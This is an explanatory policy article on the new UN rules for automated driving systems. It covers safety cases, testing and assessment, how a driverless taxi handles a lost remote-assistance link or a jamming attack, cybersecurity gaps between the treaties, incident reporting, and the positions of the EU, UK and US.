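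The manufacturer must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. In June the drafters added a requirement to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. For example, if engineers have compared a simulator with reality only on dry roads, its results can't support a claim about braking on ice.

The Alliance objects that the rules on simulation extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and that nothing defines how much validation is "sufficient", so testing might never end. The first complaint is reasonable if an authority starts judging staff by their diplomas, but a simulation is of little use unless somebody competent has compared it with a real car. The second is harder to answer. For fallback tests, a Commission proposal for the guidance would have manufacturers explain their choice and number of scenarios, but it dropped an earlier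 reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, so two companies could justify very different numbers.

Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. They choose scenarios based on the design domain and the manufacturer's safety claims, and may test at or beyond the edge of that domain. If a company claims that its taxi will not set off in snow, an assessor can check that it stays parked. The draft guidance also allows virtual tests within the simulator's capability. These can cover many variations with little effort, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, any errors in it will also affect the assessor's results.

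### How a safety case works

The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the taxi stops safely when it loses its link to remote assistance". Evidence for this claim might be a record of 300 successful stops on a test track. The argument explains why stops on a track are a reason to expect safe stops on a street with parked cars and tram lines. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because the evidence often looks convincing without it.

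The overall claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk is too broad to test, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly. They also have to argue that the smaller claims together establish the overall claim. For example, if they divide the taxi's operating area by type of road and forget tunnels, the overall claim could be false even if every smaller claim is true.

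A good safety case also records the doubts about each claim, which specialists call defeaters. For example, the track may have been wider than a city street, or the testers may have cut the link only on straight roads. Engineers can answer a doubt with new evidence, change the design, narrow the claim, or state that some risk remains. An assessor should be suspicious of a safety case that records no doubts.

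The rules require the safety case to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by falling back, using redundant or different systems, or withdrawing an automated function. For the driving standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the guidance would have the manufacturer explain how it determined what a competent and careful driver would do, allowing for national differences. For example, an assessor could ask why the manufacturer assumed that such a driver leaves one metre beside a cyclist when careful drivers in that country leave 1.5 metres.

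Assessors also need to judge whether the tests cover enough. Another Commission proposal would have them consider the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together, because none of these is enough to show coverage on its own.

### When the link fails by itself

If the taxi loses its link to remote assistance, it can still drive, but nobody can help if it gets stuck behind a double-parked lorry. Suppose its designers decide that when the link fails, the taxi should drive to the nearest suitable stopping place, at most a minute away. They could divide the claim that it stops safely into four parts.

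| Smaller claim | Evidence about faults | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi notices that the link is down | Tests in which engineers cut the link and time the response | Replay old messages so that a dead link looks alive |
| It can reach a stopping place without help | Track tests and simulated trips without a link | Jam satellite positioning at the same time |
| The stopping place is safe | Simulated link failures throughout the area | Choose the worst place and moment |
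| Somebody can move the taxi afterwards | Exercises with recovery crews | Stop more taxis than the crews can reach |

If the assistance centre sends a message every half second and the taxi treats four missing messages as a failure, the taxi detects the failure after about two seconds. At 50 km/h, it travels about 28 metres in that time.

Judging whether a taxi stops in a safe place is partly a statistical problem. By the same calculation as for the EU's indicative death rate, 300 safe stops in 300 tests show with 95% confidence that the taxi stops unsafely less than 1% of the time. But in a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each lose the link once a week, a 1% rate would mean ten unsafe stops a week. If 30,000 simulated link losses produce no unsafe stops, the upper limit falls to 0.01%, or one unsafe stop every ten weeks, provided that the simulator is accurate.

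An assessor should ask where in the city those 30,000 failures happened. If the engineers spread them evenly over the map, they included too few in tunnels and around crowded stadiums, where links are more likely to fail and stopping places may be scarce. A network failure can also cut off every taxi in a district at once. If 60 taxis then look for 40 spaces, 20 won't find one, even though each would have passed the test alone. The engineers could add a second mobile network, let the taxis drive further, or restrict the claim to districts with enough space.

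The link may also slow down without failing. An assistant's permission to pass the lorry might arrive five seconds late, after a cyclist has moved into the gap. The claim about a lost link does not cover this case, so the engineers need another claim, for example that the taxi ignores any permission more than a second old.

### When somebody attacks the link

A jammer has the same immediate effect as a broken mast, so the tests of how the taxi responds are still useful. But the statistics no longer help, because an attacker can wait near the one stopping place in 10,000 that is dangerous and jam every taxi that approaches. The engineers therefore have to find the dangerous places and prevent the taxi from choosing them, instead of showing that they are rare. They also can't rely on the second network, because a strong jammer may block both.

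An attacker could also make a broken link look healthy by recording the centre's routine messages and replaying them while blocking the real ones. The taxi may then not detect that it has lost contact. To prevent this, each message needs a unique number protected by a digital signature. Cutting the link 300 times doesn't test this protection, so the evidence has to come from a design review and from testers who try to defeat it.

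The designers might also reconsider whether the taxi should stop when it loses its link. German law requires it to stop, despite the risk of jamming. If the taxis keep driving until they need help, jamming disrupts them less, but passengers cannot reach the centre while the link is down. The UN drafters listed remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the first version does not address, so a manufacturer using the UN rules has to choose how the taxi responds to a lost link and defend that choice in the safety case.

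The UK returned to the subject of remote support in October 2026. It proposed first agreeing on terms that distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, fleet monitoring, and remote termination, which disables the automated driving system from afar. Rules might follow on how a vehicle must behave when it does not receive the remote support it expects. They should cover jamming as well as faults such as broken masts, or manufacturers could comply by providing evidence about faults alone.

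### Where the UN rules leave cybersecurity

Whether anyone outside the company examines these attacks depends on the country. NHTSA's notice lists six main parts of the draft global regulation, from driving requirements to monitoring after deployment, and cybersecurity is not one of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's cybersecurity group refers to "cyber and software provisions" in the global regulation and to similar requirements in Regulation No. 185. But the detailed duties to analyse threats and control software updates are in Regulations No. 155 and No. 156.

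In a country that applies all three regulations, an authority examines the broken mast under No. 185 and the jammer under No. 155. The manufacturer could connect the two by citing specific security tests in the safety case. If it supports the claim that the taxi detects a lost link with only the No. 155 certificate, the assessor learns that the company manages cyber risks, but not whether the taxi would still detect the loss if someone replayed earlier messages.

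Members of the 1998 Agreement have only the forum's non-binding recommendations in place of No. 155. A country could adopt the global regulation in full and thoroughly examine the response to a broken mast, yet have no comparable rule for the jammer. This is the largest gap between the two instruments for the countries most likely to rely on the 1998 Agreement, including the United States.

The cybersecurity group may help to close it. Its draft mandate of June 2026, which it sent to the forum's working party for approval in September, runs until November 2029. One task is to support and review how the forum's groups apply cybersecurity and software provisions, notably for the global regulation. Final drafts from a second phase of work on both sets of rules are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the review takes until the end of the mandate, it will come too late for those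 amendments.

### Recording and reporting

Every vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related data and protects them against tampering. Investigators must be able to read the data through an electronic interface, in a standard format, and get the manufacturer's help in interpreting them. The recording must include images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so such a recording would have covered the whole period in which the system made its errors.

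The record of an attack would be less complete because, as the UK noted in its October list of drafting problems, the rules do not provide for recording remote termination. If an attacker used remote termination to stop a hundred taxis, investigators might have to rely on the operator's computers, which the attacker may have altered.

Manufacturers must notify authorities of critical occurrences promptly, report significant ones soon afterwards and submit regular reports on trends. An injury that needs "medical attention" can make an occurrence reportable. The Alliance objects that this would cover an injury for which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also argues that the need for towing is a poor measure of severity, because slight sensor damage can immobilise an automated car. The second point is persuasive, and the Commission has proposed thresholds based on the change in speed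 during a crash, which is easier to measure consistently.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the report on each event should also state whether the vehicle had left its design domain, whether it was moving to a minimal risk condition and whether anyone was assisting remotely. It wants companies to report how many miles their systems have driven as well. With those details, a regulator could find out, for example, whether most bad stops follow a lost link.

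Proposed guidance would help similarly by listing departures from the remote intervention described in the safety case as an example of what to report, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. If a company's safety case assumes that a remote assistant answers within ten seconds but the answer usually takes a minute, the authority could learn of the delay before it hurt anyone.

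The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs of crashes. Researchers tested some of these on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance would identify the more dangerous one about 88% of the time, a score of 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are useful for monitoring a fleet, though software may crash even when it has kept a good following distance.

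### Judging without pass marks

Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which seldom want the same thing from a regulator, both told NHTSA that the "competent and careful" standard needs objective criteria. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to be able to check compliance, while the Alliance wants companies to know whether they comply. They are right that the phrase alone leaves most of the judgment to the assessor. One assessor may think a careful driver would slow to 30 km/h beside a school, while another would expect 20.

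The drafters had good reasons for setting few limits. The rules have to cover motorways and city streets, taxis and lorries, and technologies that do not exist yet, and they have to work under two treaties. The forum could agree on numerical limits for Regulation No. 157 because it covered a system that did one task on one kind of road. But the drafters could still have set some limits for particular situations, such as the EU's formula for vehicles that cut in. China is already writing a national regulation based on the global one, with additional and more detailed provisions.

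Because the rules set few limits, more depends on the assessor. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge complex driving, and it argues that any review of a company's processes is subjective, whoever does it. Both concerns are fair, but the company's own engineers are no less subjective and have more at stake. Consumer Reports draws the better conclusion that a safety case would become a "documentation exercise" without independent evaluation.

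No. 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval, the UK replied that they apply only to authorities that grant one. This keeps the burden on small countries low, but a country may have to accept an approval without having anyone qualified to question it.

The UK has found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. In those places, even a skilled assessor will have to improvise. The Guidance and Interpretation Document should help, since it pairs the regulatory text with explanations and examples, but it cannot add obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027. No. 185 could take effect about two months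 earlier, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

Even good assessors are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a vehicle is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a fire on a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft killed all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A company whose driverless taxis have covered millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake.

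The UN rules offer some protection, because auditors, confirmatory tests and reports from the road can all show that a manufacturer's claims are wrong. The motoring federation FIA (2026), in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, regards the rules as a beginning and operational experience as the true test. But that experience comes after people have been exposed to the risk. As an additional safeguard, a separate team could try to prove each claim false before approval. For the lost link, that team should include someone who knows how to use a jammer.

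Newer software makes the argument harder to construct. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model performs the whole driving task, so engineers cannot examine perception and planning separately. Japan told the expert group in October that such systems can adapt flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that their decisions are hard to understand and reproduce. If engineers cannot find out why the taxi misjudged a cyclist, they can test whether an update fixed that case but will struggle to argue that it fixed similar ones. Japan suggested identifying the problems before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

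### What the EU, the UK and the United States intend

UN News lists the European Union, the UK, the United States, Canada, China and Japan among the supporters of the new rules but gives no vote count. The 1998 Agreement requires consensus, so no member present can have voted against the global regulation. The United States had no vote on No. 185 because it does not belong to the 1958 Agreement.

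The EU had prepared for both texts. On 1 June, according to the Council of the EU, the European Commission proposed a common position on that month's votes, including the vote on the new automated driving regulation. Since EU law incorporates UN Regulations, No. 185 is the natural basis for approvals there. The Commission must still reconcile it with its own 2022 regulation, which limits most driverless types to 1,500 vehicles a year. Until it does, a manufacturer could hold a UN approval that other countries must accept but be unable to sell large numbers in the EU.

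The UK can also apply No. 185, and its government favours alignment with international rules. The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026), discusses the regulation in a separate section. British officials are considering whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. A developer could then undergo one audit and supply several carmakers. However, the developer might withhold information that a carmaker needs, and responsibility after a crash could be unclear.

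Sidley thinks the US government will "almost certainly" not write the UN text into domestic law. The Alliance supported the global regulation but opposes any domestic version that conflicts with self-certification. It hopes for some mutual recognition between members of the two treaties, and suggests that NHTSA could assess vehicles against voluntary standards or through its crash-rating programme. This would give foreign authorities more to rely on than a manufacturer's certificate.

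The UN's ideas are more likely to reach American companies through NHTSA's voluntary guidance. In October, the agency told the UN expert group that it would publish the successor to its 2017 guidance in chapters, and that the comment period on the topics is due to close on 31 July 2027. The 15 possible chapters include safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance, but none is about cybersecurity. Unless NHTSA adds a chapter on it or covers attacks in the remote assistance chapter, an American company could follow the new guidance by considering only accidental failures, such as a broken mast, and not attacks.
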